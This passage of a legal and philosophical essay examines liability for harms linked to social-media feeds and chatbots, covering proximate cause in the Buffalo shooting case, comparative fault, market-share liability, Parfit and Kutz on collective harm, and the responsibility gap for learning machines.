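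She thought the chain had broken because the gunman had researched and planned the attack at length and it was extraordinarily violent. Planning is good evidence that an act was deliberate, but New York's judges have not always treated a deliberate killing as breaking the chain. In *Scurry v. New York City Housing Authority* (2023), attackers had killed women they were targeting in public housing, allegedly after entering through doors with broken locks. The same court refused to hold that the attackers' determination automatically broke the chain. The cases differ because locks, unlike endless feeds, are designed to keep attackers out.

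Halligan also knew of no court that had held that provocative content proximately caused a violent crime. *Rice* comes close, but that court only allowed the claims to continue, and the publisher had conceded its intentions. Halligan was also concerned about scale. If a correlation between social media use and a user's harmful act were enough, liability "would sweep broadly, to say the least". This concern resembles Andrews's "practical politics" more than a finding about what caused the shooting. Courts can legitimately consider it when deciding how far liability should go, but a jury could hear evidence stronger than a correlation, such as the gunman's viewing history.

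Her remaining reason was that the plaintiffs' case depended partly on the racist posts that the platforms made available. This was a problem for them, because to avoid Section 230 they had to argue that the platforms were addictive whatever they displayed. Compulsive scrolling by itself makes lost sleep and depression foreseeable, but not a racist massacre. The attack becomes foreseeable only if the racist material is part of the explanation, and then the claim starts to look like one about other people's posts.

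#### The dissent and the briefs

Judge Jenny Rivera, writing for the three dissenters, would have let the case continue. According to Reuters' *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting* (2026), she thought juries should decide whether the prevalence of mass shootings had put the companies on notice that defective products, and a failure to warn about them, could trigger such violence. Peltz (2026), in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*, reports that the dissenters also cited the gunman's diary, where he called himself an online "addict" and wrote that his mental health had "seriously degraded". The diary is stronger evidence that the platforms affected him than that the companies could have foreseen the attack, since they had presumably not read it, and most people whose mental health declines never attack anyone.

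The prevalence of mass shootings also gives the plaintiffs only limited help. A court cannot call such attacks unimaginable, but the companies needed a reason to connect them with addictive design, and prevalence alone does not provide one. Similarly, a hardware shop knows that burglaries are common but has no reason to expect one from the next person who buys a ladder.

The plaintiffs' law firm, Gupta Wessler (2026), tried to make that connection in its brief by arguing that the attack should not have surprised the companies, because they deliberately exploited psychological weaknesses to keep people scrolling, and some of the resulting addicts become isolated, ill and violent. The brief quoted the gunman's statement that he had spent "actual years" of his life online, and said that he expressed deep sorrow once he lost access to the platforms. This last point bears on whether he acted freely.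 If the platforms had impaired him in the way a drug might, his decision would do less to break the causal chain. But his months of planning suggest a settled purpose, and people also regret free choices.

In the *Brief for Defendants-Respondents* (Willen, Margo and colleagues, 2026), the companies denied that their conduct was a "legal cause" of the injuries and denied that New York law required them to protect strangers from a user's crimes. Both sides cited *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), the leading New York case on intervening acts. In that case, a driver who had neglected his epilepsy medication had a seizure and crashed into a poorly protected roadworks site, where boiling enamel burned a worker. The court held that an intervening act may break the chain if it is extraordinary, unforeseeable in the normal course of events, or far removed from the defendant's conduct, but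 that juries should usually decide whether it does. It upheld the verdict for the worker because the contractor should have expected that a car might enter the site, even if it could not have predicted a seizure.

Both briefs also cited *Hain v. Jamison* (2016), in which a car struck a woman who had apparently stopped to help a farm's escaped calf, and *Bonsignore v. City of New York* (1982), in which a disturbed police officer shot his wife. In *Bonsignore* a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the city, which had done too little to identify unstable officers. These cases favour the plaintiffs because they show that neither a victim's decision nor a deliberate shooting always breaks the chain. They also favour the companies, because in both it is easy to say what danger the precaution was meant to prevent. The farm had to keep its animals off the road, and the city required its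 officers to carry guns.

The plaintiffs' best precedent may have been *In re September 11 Litigation* (2003), which Gupta Wessler also cited. A federal judge refused to dismiss claims that airlines and others had been careless about security before the 2001 attacks. Hardly any crime was more extraordinary, but airport screening exists to stop hijackers, so an attack can be extraordinary and still be among the risks that the defendant had to guard against. The majority's brief opinion would be more convincing if it explained why violence by radicalised users is not a risk that should influence how a feed works.

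### Whether personalised recommendation makes violence more foreseeable

The plaintiffs could say that a personalised feed differs from a film or a video game because the company knows what each person watches. The maker of a violent game sells the same disc to everyone, whereas a feed's program uses its record of the hours a particular user has spent on racist videos to choose the next one.

Suppose a hypothetical platform has 100 million users, of whom 20 will commit an attack, so the chance that a random user is a future attacker is 1 in 5 million. Suppose also that a program can use viewing records to flag 90% of the future attackers, while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 18 attackers and about 100,000 harmless people, so the chance for a flagged user is about 1 in 5,600. That is about 900 times the chance for users in general, but the company would still be wrong about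 nearly everyone it suspected.

Whether a risk of 1 in 5,600 is foreseeable enough depends on what the company would have to do about it. It would be a poor reason to report 100,000 people to the police, but it could be a good reason to stop recommending videos that praise massacres to them, since they would lose little and could still search for the videos. The second *Wagon Mound* ruling supports this approach, because it required people to deal with small risks that are easy to avoid. The change would be harder to justify if the program also suppressed lawful political opinions, which would raise serious objections about free speech.

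The calculation assumes that a company has built such a program. The scores in an ordinary feed predict whether someone will click, share, reply or watch another video, not whether he will hurt anybody. The legal test is what a reasonable company would have foreseen. A company could truthfully say that its program never identified the Buffalo gunman as dangerous, but that is not a complete answer if the company had the data and chose never to look for warning signs.

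Foreseeing that a user may become violent is also different from foreseeing that recommendations will make him violent. Stray, Baker and colleagues found that new feed rankings had no effect on average support for partisan violence, but an experiment with fewer than 10,000 people could not detect an effect on something that one user in several million does. Researchers therefore have little evidence either way about the rare people who matter most in these cases. If the feed only reflects an interest the user already had, personalisation makes his violence easier to predict without making the feed a cause of it.

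If the gunman searched for racist material before any platform recommended it, his own interest probably came first. If he began searching only after the recommendations, the plaintiffs' account is more plausible. The companies hold the records that would show the order, but the plaintiffs may never get to use them because the New York court dismissed the case on the complaints alone.

Conversations with a chatbot give an operator better information than clicks do. If the Florida gunman asked ChatGPT about weapons and about the time and place of an attack in a single conversation, his messages would have pointed to a specific danger more clearly than a list of watched videos. If he asked these questions on different days, mixed in with ordinary ones, OpenAI has a much stronger argument that it could not have known.

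The closest legal comparison may be *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists who know, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Not every state follows *Tarasoff*, and an operator with hundreds of millions of users doesn't have a relationship with each of them like a therapist has with a patient. But if a court extended the duty to chatbots, the words "should know" would matter, because operators liable only for threats that an employee had read could reduce their liability by reading fewer conversations.

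## Sharing responsibility when many people and many outputs contribute

The patient in the drug example can blame the person who wrote the "safe" page and the operator that put it first, and both can reply that the patient should have checked. All three may be at fault. When several people's faults contribute to an injury, courts divide the cost among them.

### How courts divide the cost

Under comparative fault, jurors give each person a percentage of the total fault, and the injured person's own percentage reduces the compensation. Nearly every US state has adopted this approach, and the American Law Institute responded with a volume on dividing liability in its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. If a user's injury costs $100,000 and jurors assign 50% of the fault to the page's author, 30% to the operator and 20% to the user, the user can recover $80,000.

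Who pays the $80,000 depends on the state. Under joint and several liability, the user can collect all of it from either defendant. *A Critique of the Restatement (Third), Apportionment* (2000) explains that the user cannot collect it twice. If the operator pays the full amount, it can sue the author for a contribution of $50,000. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the user gets $30,000 from the operator and has to pursue the author for the rest. Authors of web pages are often anonymous or have no money. If this one cannot pay, the $50,000 loss falls on the operator under joint and several liability and on the user under several liability.

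Some contribution rules ignore degrees of fault. Open Casebook's *Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act (1955)* notes that a "pro rata" share means an equal share. Under that rule, the author and the operator would owe $40,000 each.

ALEC, an organisation that drafts model laws for mostly conservative state legislators, has proposed rules that would favour operators. Its *Fair Share Act* keeps joint and several liability for people who deliberately pursue a common plan to commit an intentional tort, so it would not apply to an operator that carelessly promoted a stranger's page. Its *Comparative Fault Act* bars claimants whose fault exceeds everyone else's combined. A user who lost $100,000 after dismissing a pharmacist's clear warning might be found 60% at fault and recover nothing, whereas a purely proportional rule would award $40,000.

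The *Comparative Fault Act* also has jurors assign fault to people the user has not sued. If that includes companies that Section 230 protects, the user could lose the operator's 30% share without being able to sue the operator.

### Why fault and causal effect give different shares

The Alaska Legislature's *SB 899* (1982), a bill on comparative fault, required jurors to consider both the nature of each party's conduct and the extent to which it caused the damage. Causal effects are hard to use as shares of responsibility because they can add up to more than the total harm.

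In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) describes a case in which a hundred people will die unless four rescuers all take part. He argues that each rescuer saves all hundred, with the help of the others, rather than 25. A rescuer who believed they saved only 25 would leave to save 50 other people single-handedly. The hundred would then die, so the total death toll would be 50 higher than if the rescuer had stayed.

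The same can be true of an injury. If the patient would have stayed well without any one of the page, the ranking or the decision to take the pills, each of the three accounts for the whole injury. Group rates have the same problem. In the drug example, putting a warning first would prevent 24 hospitalisations per 10,000 users. Suppose that only one "safe" page existed. If its author had never posted it, the same 24 would not have happened. The two effects add up to 48, which is twice the actual harm.

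Fault can vary while these effects stay the same. With the same list, user and 24 hospitalisations, jurors might assign most of the fault to the operator if the author is a blogger who honestly misread a label and the operator ignored three complaints from pharmacists. They might assign nearly all of it to the author if the author sells drug A and knowingly tricked a well-designed filter.

With four "safe" pages, dividing responsibility by causal effect can leave authors paying nothing. Whichever page ranks first, its author can say that one of the other three would have taken its place. In Parfit's example, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed. Neither made a difference, but he thinks both acted wrongly because they killed the victim together. To avoid blaming bystanders, he counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the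 harm by acting differently. In the drug example, the operator could have prevented the harm by acting alone, so this rule would leave out the four authors. That seems too lenient to a careless author. The NESS test works better here because it counts the page the user actually read as a cause, even if another page would have replaced it.

Courts can divide some injuries according to the harm each party caused. If one chatbot's advice makes a patient ill for a week, and another's delays treatment and adds a month, each operator can pay for its own part. In *Causal Comparisons*, Strassfeld examines several meanings of "a more important cause" and concludes that courts can compare causes by combining two of them, roughly how different things would have been without each cause and how responsible each party was. If any of three people could have prevented a single hospital stay, the first comparison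 is a tie, so the shares have to depend on fault.

### A small risk for 50 million people

Liability can be divided only if a victim can prove causation. Suppose an operator changes its ranking program, and the yearly risk of some injury rises from 10 to 11 per million among its 50 million users. Yearly injuries then rise from 500 to 550. If the change prevents no injuries, it causes 50 of the 550, so the probability that it caused any given victim's injury is 50 ÷ 550, or about 0.09. Unless something distinguishes those 50 victims from the other 500, no victim can show that the change more likely than not caused their injury.

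Each of those 550 verdicts would probably be correct, yet the operator would pay nothing for the 50 injuries the change caused. The same rule can make an operator pay too much. If the risk rose from 10 to 21 per million, there would be 1,050 injuries, of which the change caused 550. The probability of causation would be 0.52, and all 1,050 victims could win, including the 500 whose injuries the change did not cause.

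The average may hide a concentrated risk, as with the users who did and did not open the "safe" page. If only one million users ever saw the harmful page, and the change caused all 50 extra injuries among them, their risk rose from 10 to 60 per million. The probability of causation for each of the 60 injured people in that group is then 50/60, or 0.83. Some claims that look hopeless on the average figures could therefore become strong if the operator's logs show that the claimant saw the page.

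The operator may not know that it has caused any injuries. Reliably detecting a rise in injuries from 10 to 11 per million takes about 165 million people in each group, by the earlier formula for the size of an experiment. Each group would need over three times as many people as the operator has users. An expert would instead have to combine separate estimates for each step between reading and injury.

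### Parfit on small chances and small effects

Parfit thinks it is a mistake to ignore tiny chances when they affect very many people or recur very often. It may be irrational to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. But if nuclear reactor designers ignored such chances, and each of many components had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, a catastrophe would happen fairly soon. By this reasoning, a change that adds a one-in-a-million risk of injury for each of 50 million users should count as 50 injuries when the operator decides whether to make it.

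Parfit's best-known example concerns effects too small for anyone to feel. In the Bad Old Days, each of a thousand torturers turned a switch a thousand times on one victim. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but together they caused severe pain. Later, each torturer presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer just as much, though no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. He concludes that each of these "Harmless Torturers" acts just as wrongly as before, because together they inflict great suffering.

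The ranking change is an easier case than the Harmless Torturers. One company causes all 50 injuries, so we don't need to appeal to a group, and the victims notice being hurt. Only the cause is hidden, as when a dose of radiation leads to cancer years later. The Harmless Torturers are more like several apps that each cost a teenager a few minutes of sleep, or a thousand accounts that each repost one false claim. Parfit's principle covers people who know what their acts do together and expect enough others to act the same way. A person who believes the claim and reposts it does not meet that condition, but an app company that has studied how teenagers sleep might.

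Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, accepts Parfit's conclusion about imperceptible effects but disputes his arguments for it. Her examples are the people who allegedly suffered slight, unnoticed harm after the Chernobyl explosion and the toxic leak at Bhopal.

Parfit also explains why people find such cases hard. In a small community, it is plausible that someone has done harm only if a particular person has grounds for complaint. This stopped being true once one person's acts could slightly affect millions of people. Tort law still requires a particular person with a complaint, so 50 injuries may not produce a single successful claim.

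### Kutz on taking part

Large companies rarely leave a ranking change to one person. Some employees choose the goal, others train the model or run the tests, and each can say the change would have gone ahead without them. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, Kutz, a philosopher of law, rejects the common assumptions that people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and only if they could have controlled it. In *Moral Accountability and Collective Action*, Kutz (2000) warns that if people answer only for the effects they produce, nobody will answer for the most important harms of modern life.

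Kutz's alternative is the Complicity Principle, quoted in Lawson's *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing* (2011). Under this principle, people are accountable for a harm they intentionally take part in, "independently of the actual difference" they make. Kutz's example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden, in which so many crews took part that none made an individual difference. Each crew member is accountable for the raid because he meant to do his part in it.

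The principle fits a ranking team less well, because bombing the city was the aim of the raid, whereas the team wants people to use the product and the injuries are a side effect. Lawson would extend the principle to people who knowingly take part in a collective harm. An engineer who launched the change after reading an internal estimate of 50 injuries would be blameworthy, but a colleague who never saw the estimate would not. On its own, this would give companies a reason not to make estimates, so a sensible version would also cover people who could easily have found out and chose not to.

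Critics reply that nobody can take part in a wrong without helping to cause it. In *Complicity*, Bazargan-Forward (2017) argues that ordinary causal accounts can handle the typical cases, though he leaves some room for genuine complicity. The dispute matters little for engineers who wrote part of the change, since each contributed to the harm, as each mill owner contributed to polluting the creek in *Warren v. Parkhurst*. It matters more for someone who merely approved of the project. In either case, Kutz's principle helps assign blame within a company but does not help the 550 victims prove their claims.

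### Paying in proportion to risk

Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules of proof when victims could not identify who had hurt them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a shot hit his eye. Nobody could tell whose shot it was, so the California Supreme Court made both hunters liable for the whole injury unless one could prove the shot was not his.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell alleged that DES, a drug doctors gave her mother to prevent miscarriage, had caused her tumour. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and after so many years nobody could say which one had supplied her mother. The Supreme Court of California would not make the five companies in the appeal pay all her damages, because the actual supplier might not have been among them. It also rejected the claim that the companies had acted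 together, since copying one another's tests and marketing did not amount to a common plan. Instead, it held that if Sindell sued companies with a substantial share of the market, each would pay a share of her damages equal to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the drug her mother took.

Justice Richardson, dissenting, objected that a company could have to pay even though it had much more likely than not played no part. The majority replied that over many cases each company would pay for roughly the harm its own drug had caused. In 1985 the Supreme Court of California decided that a maker with 10% of the market did not have a substantial share.

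The market-share rule in *Sindell* would be most useful to a patient who remembers a false answer but has lost the conversation and cannot say which chatbot gave it. But chatbots do not share a formula, as the drugs in *Sindell* did, so market share could be a poor guide. Suppose chatbot A answers 60% of drug questions and wrongly calls a combination safe 1% of the time, while chatbot B answers 40% and is wrong 3% of the time. Of 10,000 questions, A gives 60 false answers and B gives 120. B is twice as likely to have misled the patient, yet dividing damages by market share would make A pay more.

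Victims of the ranking change know who the operator is but not whether the change hurt them, whereas Sindell could argue that a drug had made her ill but could not identify its maker. A court could still extend the approach from her case by making the operator pay each victim in proportion to the probability that the change caused the injury. If each injury costs $1 million, each of the 550 victims would receive about $91,000, and the operator would pay $50 million, which equals the cost of the harm it caused. But the 50 people it hurt would receive 9% of their losses, and the other 500 would receive money for injuries it did not cause.

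American courts generally do not go this far. Open Casebook's *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation* reproduces a comment saying that people who blame a toxic substance for a disease must meet the ordinary standard of proof. Proportional payment would also depend on the estimate of one extra injury per million. The operator would owe $100 million if the true figure were two, and nothing if it were zero.

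### Regulating the ranking itself

A regulator can judge the ranking policy without finding the 50 victims, although the operator may still describe the policy as a failure to act. The regulator could fine the operator for the expected harm, which is $1 per user in this case, or require tests before a change goes live. Since nobody could measure the injuries reliably, the tests would have to cover earlier steps, such as how often the top result for a dangerous drug combination carries a warning. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess the risks of their services every year, including risks from their recommender systems.

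Regulation can also protect careful companies. Parfit describes fishermen who each gain by catching more, though they all lose if everyone does. He distinguishes moral solutions, in which people restrain themselves, from political ones, which change what people can do or the consequences of doing it. An operator that gives up clicks to make its feed safer may lose users to a rival that does not, so a rule for all companies would probably work better than relying on each company's restraint.

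A regulator can count benefits that a court hearing one patient's claim might ignore. If the same change also prevented 200 injuries of another kind, banning it would lead to more deaths or worse health overall. But the 50 people it hurt would still get no compensation unless the regulator paid the fines into a fund for victims.

### The responsibility gap

For some harms, there may be nobody to blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. Normally, a machine's operator is responsible if the machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. Matthias thinks this division no longer works when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory.

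In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower learn from the building's traffic and leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting, at great expense. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings. Nobody can read what a neural network has learned, since the information is spread over the strengths of its connections. If the lifts learn by trial and error, mistakes are unavoidable and do not prove that anyone programmed them badly. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

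A chatbot that invents a rule about taking the drugs four hours apart looks like a similar case, because nobody at the company wrote the rule or could have predicted it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) applies Matthias's argument to people who use language models as advisers. It adds that researchers, designers, service providers, owners, regulators and users can all blame one another, because none of them controls any particular answer.

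One reply is that companies can foresee a type of error without foreseeing each instance. An operator that knows its summaries contain some unsupported claims can expect a few of them to be about medicines. Matthias partly allows for this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts that learn without properly advertising their dangers. People decide whether to release a system, and they can make that decision carelessly. This leaves a smaller responsibility gap, for errors that careful testing would not have revealed.

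Two legal rules can help the patient get compensation before blame is settled, although neither explains why the model produced those words. The EU's product liability directive can make a company pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the company took care. When companies blame one another, joint and several liability lets the patient collect from one and leave it to recover from the rest, provided that a court has found at least one of them liable.

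Group decisions can produce a responsibility gap even when no learning machine is involved. Suppose three managers vote on whether a ranking change is safe and whether it is useful, and the company launches it if a majority says yes to each question. Ana thinks it is both, Ben thinks it is safe but useless, and Carla thinks it is useful but dangerous. Each question gets two yes votes, so the company launches the change, although Ben and Carla both oppose it. Several AI agents that vote on an answer could likewise reach a result that most of them would reject.

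*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a theorem by Braham and van Hees about decisions like this. If a procedure never leaves a gap in responsibility and never fragments it, one person must determine the outcome, which they call a dictatorship. A company could give one executive the final say over ranking changes, and everyone would know whom to blame. But Carla's worry about safety would then affect the decision only if the executive listened to her.

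The remaining possibility is that the system itself is responsible. The disagreement over whether machines can act for reasons also affects this question. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes one camp that would accept a sufficiently complex AI system as a moral agent and another that denies that current systems are moral agents.

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that models which generate text by predicting probable next tokens, including reasoning models, cannot have the commitments that responsibility requires, even though people can judge their outputs as right or wrong. Describing the mechanism is not enough to establish this, since a description of neurons does not mention commitments either. But sceptics about AI responsibility do not have to prove that no machine could ever be responsible, because nobody has shown that a present-day chatbot understands what it would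 mean to answer for a patient's injury.

It matters little to the patient whether the chatbot is a moral agent. An employer usually has to pay for harm that its employees carelessly do at work, even though employees are moral agents. The operator would have no better excuse if its chatbot turned out to be one too.
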